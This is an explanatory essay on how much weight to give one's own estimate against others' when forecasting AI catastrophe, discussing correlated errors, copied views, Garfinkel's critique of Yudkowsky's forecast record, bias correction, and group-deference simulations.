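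You gain less by averaging your estimate with another person's if you both tend to make the same mistakes, though equal weights are still best if you are equally accurate. If your typical error is half the other person's, the best weight on your own estimate is 0.8 when your errors are uncorrelated with theirs, and it rises to 1 when the correlation is 0.5. At that point the other estimate can't improve yours, even though it contains some information.

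Your weight should also depend on how many people in the group reached their estimates independently. If the group has nine members, each as accurate as you, and all reached 1% independently, your weight should be 0.1, and averaging probabilities gives 2.9%. If eight of them copied the ninth, you are disagreeing with one person, so your weight should be 0.5 and the average is 10.5% again.

This kind of copying seems to happen among people who work on AI risk. *The problem of graceful deference* (2025) argues that their apparent consensus that human-level AI will arrive within ten years is partly illusory, because some of them believe it mainly on the authority of others. Its author recalls working on decision theory in 2016 mostly because Yudkowsky did, while giving people a more elaborate explanation. The author thinks this deference led the field to put too much effort into technical research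 and too little into persuading people not to build dangerous AI.

### What can justify an unequal weight?

Nobody can measure the error variance of an estimate of AI catastrophe, so you need indirect evidence of who is more accurate, such as each forecaster's record on related questions. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel argues that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky, who considers catastrophe almost certain, more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk at length.

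Garfinkel cites some of Yudkowsky's old forecasts. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology that could destroy humanity to arrive by 2010. In 2001, he thought his own small team would probably create, around 2008 or 2010, an AI that surpassed humans. In 2008, he thought a few programmers with little computing power could suddenly build an AI able to take over. Progress since then has instead depended on huge amounts of computing power and data.

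Garfinkel acknowledges that he selected bad forecasts and that a full review would make Yudkowsky's record look better. One commenter replied that original thinkers can't avoid a mixed record, and that people with clean records have often made no bold claims. On this view, Yudkowsky's record is a reason to take his ideas seriously even if his probabilities are too high. Garfinkel answered that being innovative is different from having trustworthy credences. That seems right for deciding how much weight to give someone's estimates, which should depend on how accurate their probabilities are. Yudkowsky's success on timing should count too, but citing only that success would also be selective.

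Time spent on the question can justify giving someone's estimate more weight if it gave them information that others lack or let them find mistakes in their reasoning. Garfinkel notes that the average estimate among people who study AI risk may be too high because of selection, so time spent is a weaker reason to trust an estimate here. If you took up the subject because you were afraid of AI, your 20% may be too high as well.

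A known bias needs correcting before you choose weights, because the formula assumes that neither estimate tends to be too high or too low. Suppose your past estimates of the odds of various disasters were typically twice as high as they should have been. Halving the odds in your 20% estimate, from 1:4 to 1:8, gives about 11%, which is the figure to combine with the group's 1%. If you only suspect that someone is biased, and it could as easily be you as the group, you have no reason to correct either figure.

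The formula does not take into account which estimate is yours. To check whether you are giving your estimate extra weight because it is yours, you can imagine that a stranger with your record, training and likely biases had said 20%, and that you belonged to the group that said 1%. If you would give the stranger's estimate a weight of 0.5, you should give your own the same weight. When you have no evidence about who is more accurate, equal weights are the natural starting point.

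### The number to act on and the view to argue for

When you make a decision on your own, such as where to donate, you should use your all-things-considered credence, since it is your best estimate. The exact number matters more for some decisions than for others. A commenter on Garfinkel's post points out that preventing a pandemic from wiping out humanity matters for our survival only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. If you are 99.99% sure that it will, you divide the value of such work by 10,000. Lowering your estimate from 20% to 5% makes little difference here, because the work keeps 80% of its value at 20% and 95% at 5%. But preventing an AI catastrophe is worth about four times as much at 20% as at 5%.

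When you contribute to a group's judgment, you should also report your independent impression. Suppose you say 20%, and a colleague whose own impression is 1% averages it with yours and reports 10.5%. A third person who averages the two reported figures gets about 15%, which gives your opinion three times the weight of your colleague's.

In an example from *Six Roles for Inclination*, a team of five votes on the answers to logic problems. Violet is right 90% of the time and the other four are each right 75% of the time, with independent errors. If everyone votes for their own answer, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If everyone copies Violet, the team is right only 90% of the time, even though each of the others is voting for the answer they have most reason to believe. With these figures, the team loses nothing if just one member copies Violet, but if two do, Violet's answer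 always wins. Copying would make sense if Violet made mistakes only on problems that nobody else could solve either.

Partial deference can also make a group less accurate. In a comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, a reader describes a simulation in which people guess a cow's weight one after another, and each announces a mixture of their own observation and the average guess so far. The more they deferred, the more slowly the crowd's average approached the true weight. If each person after the first gives the crowd half the weight, the average guess of 100 people is about as accurate as that of 42 people who don't defer at all. If they give the crowd 90% of the weight, the average of 100 people is little better than that of two who don't defer. Most individuals still make their own guess more accurate by deferring, so they have a reason to defer even though it makes the crowd less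 accurate. They can avoid this conflict by announcing their own observation and betting on the average.

The economist Scott Sumner, whom Lewis quotes, takes this approach to economic policy. Sumner develops and defends his own theories, but thinks that economists who became dictators should implement the consensus view over their own. Lewis suspects that many people couldn't spend years on an idea they thought was probably wrong, and that some researchers may need to be overconfident to do their best work. If so, people who use those researchers' estimates can still correct for their overconfidence.

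If you record both your independent impression and the group's estimate before each question resolves, rather than only a combined figure, you can later see which was closer and adjust how much weight you give your own judgment. You can do this now with forecasts of AI test scores or company decisions. The weight you learn from those questions may not suit questions about catastrophe, but it will be better evidence of how much to trust yourself than how sure you feel.
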